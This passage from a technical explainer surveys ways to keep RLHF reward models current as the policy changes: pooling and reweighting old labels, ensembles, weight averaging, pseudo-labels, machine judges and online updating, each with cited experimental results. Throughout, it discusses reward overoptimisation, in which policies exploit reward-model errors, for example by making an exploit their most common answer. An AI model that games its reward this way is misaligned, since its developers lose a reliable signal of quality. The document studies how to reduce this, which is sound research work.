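Each reward model did poorly on the next batch, which came about four to six weeks later. Once the team added that batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on the September batch hardly changed, so the new labels had little effect on what the model had learned from the old ones.

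In a second type of test, annotators chatted with a character themselves and chose between two replies at each turn. Accuracy on the following batch was only 50 to 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These results suggest that old labels are worth keeping but can't replace a new batch. They don't show how much of the drop came from changes in the policy, because the users, prompts and product features changed as well. The team also didn't report results for a reward model trained on the newest batch alone, so the table can't show whether pooling the batches worked better than discarding the old ones. Nie and colleagues think the batches worked well together because the annotation guidelines stayed almost the same throughout.

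Noisy test labels can also hide the benefit of retraining. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. Training on these labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 59.0 to at most 60.2 per cent when the test used one randomly chosen judgement per pair. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to as much as 71.0 per cent. To check whether a new batch helped, a developer should therefore test on pairs that several people have judged.

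### When old labels mislead

A label on an old response can still be correct after the policy stops writing that way, but it becomes misleading if people's preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences gradually reverse and then settle. When 75 per cent of users changed, every method it tested got sharply worse over the first three epochs. A method that relied on its old predictions recovered more slowly than one that kept exploring, and was 3.6 points behind by the tenth epoch.

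Pooling labels from different rounds can delay the reward model's correction. Suppose people always prefer the shorter answer in the first three batches of 1,000 labels and always prefer the longer one in the fourth. A reward model fitted equally to all 4,000 labels would give the shorter answer a 75 per cent chance of winning, even though people now prefer the longer one.

The developer can keep the old labels but give them less weight:

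```
weight = exp(−age / τ)
```

With a small τ, the weight of old data falls quickly. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to stored samples from policy training, not to human labels. For the four batches, with age counted in rounds and τ = 1, the rule would give weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 from newest to oldest. The longer answer would have a 64 per cent chance of winning.

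When preferences haven't changed, this protection wastes information, because the 4,000 labels with such uneven weights are only about as informative as 2,100 equally weighted ones. Equal weights are a sensible default as long as the task and instructions stay the same. If the instructions change, the developer can have people relabel a small sample of old pairs and see how many judgements differ.

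Developers who keep only a subset of old labels should reselect it each round. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 labelled pairs by usefulness at steps 50, 150 and 250 of training. The correlation between early and late rankings was below 0.5, so many pairs that were useful at one stage were less useful at another. The study trained a policy directly on the labels, and the usefulness of a pair depended on how confident the policy already was about it. The ranking may change less for a reward model that restarts from the same pretrained weights each round.

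### Old reward models

A developer can also combine the reward models from successive rounds instead of their training data. Wolf and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Ensemble:** every reward model scores the response, and the policy trains on the mean.
- **Worst-case optimisation:** every reward model scores the response, and the policy trains on the lowest score.
- **Weight averaging:** the developer averages the parameters of the reward models, which produces a single model.

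With reward models of 70 million parameters, ensembles and weight averaging did about as well as the newest reward model alone, though weight averaging had a small advantage at moderate KL divergence. With 160 million parameters, ensembles and worst-case optimisation improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooled labels.

Older reward models probably add little because they never trained on the current policy's responses. Averaging them with the newest model can bring back errors that the new batch corrected. Larger reward models may be more accurate on unfamiliar text, which would explain why combining them worked better. But the test covers only two sizes, both far smaller than the reward models in current products.

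Successive reward models don't share a scale, which matters when a developer combines their scores. Suppose an old model gives two responses scores of 2 and 3, while a new one gives them 7 and 6. Worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score for each response, would use only the old model's scores. Gao and colleagues remove this offset by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy's average is zero, though one model's scores may still vary more than the other's.

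An ensemble keeps every old reward model in memory throughout policy training and scores each response several times. Weight averaging avoids both. But for a project with only a few thousand labels, fitting one reward model to all of them is simpler and did at least as well in these experiments.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use the previous reward model in almost the opposite way. If retraining lowered the score of a response, the old model probably overrated it, and the new one may still do so. They therefore lower the score further. In its simplest form, their correction compares with averaging as follows:

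```
average:      r_new − ½ · (r_new − r_old)
correction:   r_new + γ · (r_new − r_old)
```

If the old score is 3 and the new score is 2, averaging gives 2.5, while the correction with γ = 1 gives 1. Averaging makes sense if the change between models is mostly noise, and the correction does if the change moves the score towards its true value.

They worry that retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses then dominate the data for the next reward model. In one simulation, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 samples and received five new ones per update, so each sample was dropped after ten updates. The policy first improved and then drifted away from the best answer. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality.

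The researchers also tested a version of the correction for paired comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter language model. Excluding 374 ties, it won 242 of 443 comparisons (55 per cent) against standard retraining. Their one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the improvement could be due to chance. A version with access to the simulated labeller's true preferences won 63 per cent, but a developer wouldn't have that information. The reward model in this test updated every few steps, and the difference between two reward models fitted a month apart may be a much less reliable guide.

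### Where the policy starts

The choice of starting point made the largest difference between success and failure. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original starting policy, continuing from the latest policy, and starting from a mixture of weights:

```
next start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · latest policy
```

With η = 0, the policy restarts each round, and with η = 1, it continues from where the last round ended. With η = 0.5, the next starting point keeps half of the last round's weight change.

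Restarting was the most robust. Policies that continued became overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies with mixed weights improved steadily on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover either. Mixing worked much better with the larger reward model. The researchers suspect that mixing could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they stopped at four.

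A better reward model can't easily restore variety to a policy that has lost it. Reinforcement learning strengthens good responses only when the policy produces them. If a good kind of answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, a run of 50,000 responses will probably contain none for the reward model to score. The next batch of preference labels will also be less useful, because comparing two nearly identical answers provides little information.

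An overoptimised policy can still be useful for collecting labels. Its bad responses show where the reward model was wrong, and people's judgements of them help correct the next reward model. Restarting the policy discards its damaged weights but keeps these labels. Labels on complete nonsense, however, do little to help the reward model rank plausible answers.

Restarting each round from the initial policy uses more computation if later policies have to move further. Suppose each round should end one unit of distance further from the initial policy than the round before, and each unit costs $500 to train. Four rounds cost $2,000 if each continues from the previous policy. If each restarts, the rounds cover one, two, three and four units and cost $5,000. The extra $3,000 would buy about 2,300 labels at $1.30 each. Over 100 rounds, restarting would take 5,050 units instead of 100, so very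 frequent updates are practical only if each round continues from the previous policy.

The estimate that extra rounds bring a logarithmic gain also assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, so each reward model covers only a short stretch of training. After a restart, a single reward model has to remain reliable from the starting policy onward. Pooling helps because the labels come from every stage of training. The formula therefore doesn't describe the combination that performed best in the experiments.

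According to Nie and colleagues, Meta starts each version with supervised fine-tuning of the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Before this step, several candidate models answer recent user prompts, and the team adds the answers that the reward model scores highest to the fine-tuning data. The new version can thus learn from its predecessors' best answers without inheriting their weights.

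The 12th version tested this arrangement. On user conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range. But usage among active users, which Meta calls engagement depth, fell by 2.9 per cent in a live test. The next three versions improved again. Restarting may have contributed to this recovery, but the team had also changed its data and begun to keep that win rate below 65 per cent.

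Prompts can also go out of date. A chatbot's prompt includes the conversation so far, and an earlier version of the model wrote half of it. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent higher engagement depth. Engagement is not the same as answer quality, but refreshing the prompts required no preference labels.

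### The plateau after three rounds

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, each round brought a smaller improvement than the last, and for most methods the gains began to level off after three rounds. As the reward model came closer to the gold model, there was less left to correct. The pooled dataset also grew by a smaller proportion each time: it doubled in the second round and grew by a third in the fourth. The small reward models may have reached their limits too. The experiments don't show how much each of these factors contributed, so three rounds is not a general recommendation.

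Meta's 14th version brought its largest gain in engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the product, at 8.8 per cent. But the project also changed its training methods and added features such as image generation, so it is not a clean counterexample. Its users and their conversations also kept changing, so each new batch probably contained more new information than a fourth batch on a fixed set of simulated tasks.

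Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds. To detect it, Wolf and colleagues put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. Averages can look similar even when the two models score the top responses differently, and those responses influence training most. The difference between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. This measure is still incomplete, because the distributions would match even if the reward model gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses.

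Repeated retraining could in principle reach a point where it no longer changes the reward model. The developer would train a policy against the model, collect labels on the policy's responses, refit, and get the same model back. Wolf and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees steady progress towards this point only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally doesn't meet that condition, so further rounds may keep shifting the errors instead of removing them.

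Before paying for another round, a developer can check how close the project is to the point where new labels stop mattering. They can fit the reward model with and without the latest batch, then compare the two versions' accuracy on a few hundred new pairs kept out of both fits. If the accuracy is nearly the same, another batch of the same kind will probably add little. At Meta, adding the December batch raised accuracy on that month's conversations from 61.9 to 74.2 per cent, so the project was still far from that point.

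## Making one set of human labels last longer

When the next batch of labels is too expensive or still weeks away, a developer can try to get more out of the labels already bought. Refitting the reward model to them the same way probably changes little, but the developer also knows how the policy's probabilities have shifted and can sample its current responses at almost no cost. Some methods use this information to keep the reward model accurate for longer. Others train several reward models on the same labels, so that the policy can't easily exploit the errors of any single one.

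### Reweighting old labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama refit the reward model to the original labels, giving more weight to comparisons between two responses that the current policy is likely to write. They base their argument on a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly.

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled pairs. In 90 of them, people compared answers of 100 and 200 words and preferred the longer one. In the other 10, they compared answers of 300 and 400 words and preferred the shorter one. A reward model that can only add a fixed number of points per hundred words has to give the longer answer the same chance of winning in every pair. The best fit is a 90 per cent chance, which the model produces by adding ln 9, or about 2.2, points per hundred words. With 100 million labels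 in the same proportions, the best fit would still be about 2.2 points.

Now suppose the policy has started to write long answers, so that 90 per cent of its pairs would compare 300 words with 400. The best slope for this policy is −2.2. The old labels contain the necessary information, but only in 10 pairs out of 100. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each pair by how much more likely that kind of pair has become:

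```
short pairs:  weight = 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11     90 pairs · 0.11 = 10
long pairs:   weight = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9        10 pairs · 9    = 90
```

The weighted labels now favour the shorter answer by 90 to 10, and the slope becomes −2.2 without any new labels. A reward model that could represent a preference for medium-length answers would have fitted both kinds of pair from the start without weights.

For a language model, the weight comes from the probabilities of the two responses:

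```
w = [ π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

loss = − (1/N) · Σ w_i · log σ( r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻) )
```

As before, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy, which generated the labelled responses. The chance that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the ratio. The developer still has to know how likely the policy that generated each response was to produce it. This is easy to calculate if the responses came from the developer's own starting policy, but may be impossible for a purchased dataset with responses from unknown models.

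Large weights make the fit unstable. In the example, 10 pairs carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so the 100 labels are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the reweighted model can be than the best possible one for the current policy. The limit grows in proportion to the largest weight and, for typical models, shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. So if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many labels.

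The weights can become very large for language models because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response. If the policy has become 10 per cent more likely to choose each token in a pair of 50-token responses, the pair's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. Most old pairs get weights well below 1 because the policy is now less likely to generate those responses, so a few pairs with large weights can dominate the fit.

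### The algorithm and its results

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it in stages:

1. They fit the reward model to the labelled pairs, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage, every weight is 1.
2. They train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses. The KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the beginning of the stage, not from the original starting policy.
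3. They reset PPO's value function, a network that predicts what score a response will get, and return to step 1.

A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs and later compared the trained policies' responses with reference answers. The table gives win rates.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
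| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short instructions, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The staged method won in every setting, though only the first row averages several training runs. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used GRPO, a relative of PPO, instead of PPO. On summaries with Pythia 1B, PPO trained on 300,000 responses, as many as the three-stage version and 50 per cent more than the two-stage version, so more training doesn't explain the gains. The largest gain, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, is partly due to a weak baseline, because PPO did worse there than DPO, which reached 64.8 per cent.

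In a longer single run on Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 71.7 per cent after three stages to 74.4 after four and 74.9 after five, so reusing the old labels brought little further gain by then. The policy's answers also became slightly less varied. Qwen gave an average of 11.9 distinct answers in 20 responses to the same prompt after PPO, and 11.3 after three stages.

The extra computation is cheap. A three-stage run on eight A100 GPUs took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about $35, the price of 27 human labels at $1.30 each.

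The number of labels in these experiments, 278,496, is less typical, and collecting that many from humans at the same price would cost about $362,000. The method still beat PPO with smaller datasets, but DPO did better than the reinforcement learning methods when labels were scarce. A project with only a few thousand labels might therefore gain more from changing the training method than from reweighting.

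### How much the weights contribute

The staged method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

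Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method, and needs neither weights nor a second reward model. It lets the policy move further at each stage. If each of three stages moved the policy 10 nats in the same direction, it would end up 90 nats from its starting point, because distance is the square root of KL divergence and tripling the distance multiplies the divergence by nine. Weakening the ordinary penalty also lets the policy move further, but tuning that penalty didn't improve PPO enough to match the full method.

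That leaves 4.2 points for the refitted reward models. A difference of that size in a single run could be largely chance, since the standard deviation of win rates between runs in the main experiment was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method.

The size of the weights gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers raised each weight to the power η to reduce the variance. With η = 1, the correction is complete, and with η = 0, all labels count equally. The language model experiments used η = 0.001, which reduces the weight of a pair with a log ratio of 100 nats from around 10⁴³ to e^0.1, or about 1.1.

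The main experiments restricted the weights even further by comparing the current policy with a mixture of 90 per cent old policy and 10 per cent current policy. This limits the raw ratio to 10 and the flattened weight to 1.002. A pair with a log ratio of −100 nats would still get a weight of about 0.90. The method could therefore slightly reduce the influence of pairs that the policy no longer writes, but hardly increase the influence of any pair. In the answer-length example, an exponent of 0.001 would change the slope from +2.197 to only +2.193, while the correct slope is −2.2.

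Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens of a response. But their instruction-following responses had 106 tokens, so a true per-token average would need an exponent of about 0.009, nine times larger than the one they used.

They also tried other exponents in two-stage runs without the mixture. Win rates were 74.3 per cent with η = 0.001, 70.0 with 0.003, 74.3 with 0.01 and 72.2 with 0.03, against 64.4 for PPO. With η = 0.03, a log ratio of 100 nats gives a weight of 20, so the weighting is no longer negligible, but the policy did no better than with almost equal weights. If weighting were the main cause of the gains, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should have had a clearer effect.

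A run that refitted the reward model with equal weights would settle the question, but the researchers don't report one. Even an equally weighted refit could help if random differences in training gave the new model different errors, because a policy that had learned to exploit the old model's errors would then earn less reward from doing so.

The best evidence for importance weighting itself comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane. The experiment used raw weights and a tiny reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary PPO stalled, while the weighted version came close to the best policy in three stages. So the method can work as the theory predicts, but the language model results mostly support moving the KL reference.

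Refitting the reward model less often, at intervals of up to 100,000 responses, also gave a better final policy and more true quality at the same KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which starts again after each refit and stays inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses. With an interval of 10,000, it never becomes accurate. If this explanation is right, short intervals should do less harm in GRPO, which has no value function, but they tested only PPO. Their refits also added no new labels, so the result isn't evidence against frequent refits when new labels are available.

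Reweighting has been less useful for direct methods. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which the researchers used as a baseline, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probability of writing the two responses. This weight leaves out the starting policy's probability of writing them, so it is exact only if that policy was equally likely to write any response. WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

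### Learning from unlabelled responses

Weights can only redistribute attention among old responses. If the policy now writes text that hardly resembles any of them, the developer has to bring in new responses, even if nobody has judged them. Wu and Choudhury do this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output layer to the reward model, called a critic, and trains the parts against each other:

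- The critic learns to give labelled responses higher average scores than unlabelled ones.
- The underlying network learns to make that difference small, so that the two sets of responses have similar internal representations.
- The reward layer learns people's choices from the labelled pairs.

If good old answers and good new answers have similar representations, the old labels also help the reward model score the new answers. The difference between the critic's scores for the two sets estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Unlike KL divergence, this distance is still meaningful when the sets don't overlap.

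Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a model with 2 billion parameters. The last column shows the same model's results with labels on the new type of text.

| Labelled text → unlabelled text | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal → noisy internet posts, accuracy | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples → full dataset, accuracy | 85% | 92% | 100% |
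| Short arguments → long essays, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

For translated posts, the unlabelled text helped about as much as new labels. The most striking result is in the third row, where ten labels and 130,000 unlabelled examples gave 92 per cent accuracy. But both sets came from the same dataset, and its safe and unsafe answers were so easy to separate that a model trained with all the labels made no errors. For essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap. Of the four cases, this one is most like a policy whose answers have become much longer, because the labelled fragments had roughly 10 to 100 words and the essays 200 to 600.

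Wu and Choudhury reported that PPO trained faster when they adapted the reward model to newly sampled responses after each pass of PPO, and that the policy also did better on held-out prompts. However, the prompts only tested whether the policy correctly complied with or refused requests that looked harmful. Scoring a long answer on several qualities at once would be a much harder test.

Similar representations don't guarantee correct scores. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick the odd item out of a group. In the labelled sets, the odd item is a vegetable among fruit, and in the unlabelled sets it is a fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruit with fruit and vegetables with vegetables, learn to choose whatever isn't fruit, and get every unlabelled set wrong. Adversarial training can also be unstable.

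Policy training creates another risk. Half of the labelled responses won their comparison, but an overoptimised policy may write almost only bad responses. Forcing the policy's responses to match the labelled ones could then make half of the bad responses look like good ones. Unlabelled text shows how the policy's writing has changed, but not whether it has got better or worse.

### Pseudo-labels

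*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) turns the policy's responses into training pairs without new human labels. After one ordinary round of training, the policy writes ten answers to each instruction. A smaller language model groups answers that have the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the answers, the best-scoring answer from this group counts as preferred, and a random answer from another group counts as rejected. The researchers add these pseudo-labels to the human ones, refit the reward model and train the policy again from its starting point.

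The method brought a modest improvement on a model with 7 billion parameters. With simulated labels and judges, its win rate against a reference model was 50.2 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for PPO. With human labels and judges, it was 57.4 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for PPO. The test had 805 instructions, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the human result alone would not be convincing.

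Only 59 per cent of the pseudo-labels matched the simulated judge's preferences, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the errors were random, such a label would carry about an eighth as much information as one that is right 75 per cent of the time. Labels were less accurate when the old reward model ranked two answers (56 per cent) or the policy judged its own answers (52 per cent). The policy trained with the self-judged labels had a win rate of 46.0 per cent, slightly below ordinary PPO.

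The errors are probably not random either. Preferred answers averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449, and PPO had already more than doubled the length of answers on this benchmark. Pseudo-labels may strengthen this bias toward longer answers, which fresh human labels could correct. Pseudo-labels also cover some prompts much better than others. A prompt asking why the sky is blue passed the agreement test, but one asking for a five-word sentence about one's day did not, because good answers to creative prompts differ in meaning.

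The assumption that the most common answer is the best is least reliable when the reward model is most out of date. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the exploit may be its most common answer, and the pseudo-labels would reward it again.

Ackermann and colleagues found no public implementation, so they wrote their own and compared it with PPO in four settings. Their version did worse than PPO in three. On Pythia 1B summaries, it averaged 57.1 per cent against 62.9 for PPO, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs. They used a lower agreement threshold than the original and were testing a competing method, but the results suggest the gains depend heavily on the task and settings.

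### Several reward models from one batch

A developer can also train several reward models on the same labels, in the hope that they make different mistakes on new text. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models in a single round. Each model saw the same labels in a different order and started with different random values in its final layer. The researchers combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

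```
penalised score = mean − λ · variance
```

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has a mean of 3, so averaging favours it even though four of the five models rate it lower. Two more cautious rules favour the second response. One compares the lowest scores, which are 2 and 2.5. The other subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 0.5, the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1, while the second stays at 2.5.

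In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. The cautious rules prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but averaging the models' scores did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or had more labels, so they can supplement fresh labels as well as postpone the need for them.

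How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar its members' errors are. If each of M models has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of the average error is

```
σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / M )
```

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models removes 40 per cent of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. If all the models make exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and averaging removes none of the variance.

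Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined where useful differences between reward models come from. They pretrained five versions of the same language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries or assistant answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses.

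Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining resisted overoptimisation better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But neither removed errors that all the members shared. For example, summaries became too short when the reward favoured factual accuracy and too wordy when it favoured general quality, and assistants overused fixed answer formats. Adding more models trained on the same labels can't correct a pattern that they all learn from those labels. Pretraining five large models just to score responses would also cost far more than buying labels.

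Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the arbitrary offset between two reward models' scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Shifting each model's overall average to zero doesn't remove these differences, so the lowest or median score may depend on them instead of on quality. The researchers fixed this by adding a small penalty during reward model training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred around zero. Even then, they found that taking the lowest score worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

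*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by giving one reward model three output layers. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this design reached about the same true quality as three separate models. The three outputs share almost the whole network, which probably limits how much their errors can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews this work, cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate small adapters resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

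Weight averaging takes even less compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models on the same labels and averaged their parameters. The averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average, because they share their pretraining and stay close enough together. Averaging separate neural networks would normally ruin them, because two networks can store the same knowledge in different places. To create useful differences between the models, the researchers varied the order of the data, the learning rate, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training) and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint each model started from.

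On summaries, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, with a separate model as the judge. Averaging more reward models raised peak quality and delayed the decline. In effect, the same labels supported longer policy training, although the study didn't measure how many new labels this would replace.

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores does. Each model memorises different mistakes, and averaging the parameters largely removes these mistakes but keeps the patterns common to all the models. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the mean score failed with noisy labels. But weight averaging requires reward models that share pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found makes their errors more alike. A developer therefore can't combine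 the efficiency of weight averaging with the more varied errors of separately pretrained models.

### Machine labels

A language model can also replace people in labeling fresh pairs from the current policy. This is cheap and directly addresses the change in the policy, but the model can make errors that people don't, and more labels from the same model won't correct those errors.

Taking a majority vote reduces judges' independent errors, but not the errors they share. If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 80 per cent of the time. Having one judge vote 32 times on each pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did, reduces random variation in its answers, but not its biases.

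Such a bias may be why the gains from their machine labels levelled off early. But human labels never overtook machine labels on summaries, where people often disagreed with each other. Human labels may therefore have to be fairly consistent, or very numerous, before their lower bias matters.

The evaluation can also miss errors if the same model labels the training data and judges the results. In one of their 2025 experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both to label the training pairs and to judge the final summaries. The win rate was 57.0 per cent with PPO and 70.4 per cent with the three-stage method. The judge slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so the researchers evaluated each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. This corrects for position bias, but not for other biases, such as a preference for a certain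 style. The policy would learn that preference from the labels, and the judge would then count it as an improvement.

A judge with different training data gives a better check. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same human labels as the smaller ones, so they added a general language model that had not been trained on those labels. Two judges can still disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. The gold model and the second judge often disagreed in this way in Raychev and colleagues' story experiments.

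When a developer mixes the two kinds of label, their proportions matter more than the total. Suppose that for one type of pair, people choose the shorter answer 75 per cent of the time and a machine judge chooses it 40 per cent of the time. If m is the share of machine labels, the combined data favours the shorter answer with probability

```
0.75 · (1 − m) + 0.40 · m = 0.75 − 0.35 · m
```

This probability falls below one half when machine labels make up more than 71 per cent of the data. Machine labels are so cheap that a developer can easily pass that point. For example, $13,000 split equally between human labels at $1.30 and machine labels at $0.02 buys 5,000 human labels and 325,000 machine labels. Machine labels then make up 98 per cent of the data, and the reward model learns the wrong preference. Giving each human label 65 times the weight of a machine label would give the two kinds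 equal total weight and bring the probability back to 57.5 per cent.

To find such a bias, the developer can have people relabel a few hundred machine-labelled pairs from the current policy and check whether the judge's disagreements with them favour one kind of answer. Suppose people and the judge disagree on 80 of 400 pairs. If the judge chose the longer answer in about 40 of those, length is probably not the problem, but if it did so in 65, it has a length bias that more machine labels would reinforce. The developer should repeat the check after each large change in the policy, because the judge can go out of date too.

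## Updating after every small batch and choosing what people compare

Reweighting, ensembles and machine judges are all ways to make one batch of human labels last longer. The opposite approach is to collect labels in very small batches, update the reward model after each batch, and have people judge the policy's current responses. The reward model then changes hundreds or thousands of times instead of a handful, but the project may need far fewer labels, because each one concerns current responses and the developer can choose which responses people compare. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published evidence for this approach in March 2026.

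### Four schedules

The team started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 different training prompts. They simulated human labellers with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between its scores for two responses into a probability, then picked the winner at random according to that probability. A response with a 70 per cent chance of winning lost three times in ten, so these labels contained the kind of disagreement that Gao and colleagues' gold labels lacked.

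Labels came in batches of 64, and four schedules used them differently.

| Schedule | Who writes the labelled responses | Reward models that train the policy, per 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | 1 |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous period of 400 batches (25,600 labels) | About 8 |
| Online | The current policy | About 3,100 successive versions |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy, with an extra rule for choosing which two responses to compare | About 3,100 successive versions |

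The offline reward model also learns from 64 labels at a time, so the batch size is the same across schedules. The schedules differ in which policy wrote the responses and in whether the policy trains while labels are still arriving.

To measure progress, the simulator compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training and tuning. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer, so an unchanged policy scores 50 per cent.

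### Updating in small steps

The periodic schedule discards its reward model after each period, fits a new one to all the labels collected so far, and restarts the policy. Asghari and colleagues say that this works better with shorter periods, but that the computation becomes burdensome. With 200,000 labels, the periodic fits process about 900,000 labels, counting repeats. Refitting from scratch after every batch of 64 would process about 313 million.

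The online schedule avoids this by keeping the same reward model and adjusting it slightly. For each new label, the size of the push on the score difference is

```
push = 1 − σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )
```

The push is 0.1 if the reward model gave the chosen response a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 0.9 if it gave that response a 10 per cent chance. The algorithm adds up the effects of all 64 labels, limits the size of the total, and takes one step. Then it updates the policy and collects the next batch. 200,000 labels require 200,000 label evaluations, however many updates they are spread over.

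With incremental updating, old labels affect the reward model only through its existing weights. Wolf and colleagues found that refitting from scratch worked best when they pooled old and new labels. Refitting on the newest labels alone loses everything the earlier reward models learned, while incremental updating builds on that learning. A reward model updated in small steps could still forget gradually, and the published experiments don't isolate that risk.

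The policy gets much more training than the 64 labels alone would provide. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and the simulator labels two of them. The updated reward model then scores all 16, and the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It also trains on another 64 prompts without new labels.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but did not come close to the online schedule with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model can score extra responses, so each label influences more of the policy's training.

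### Preventing collapse

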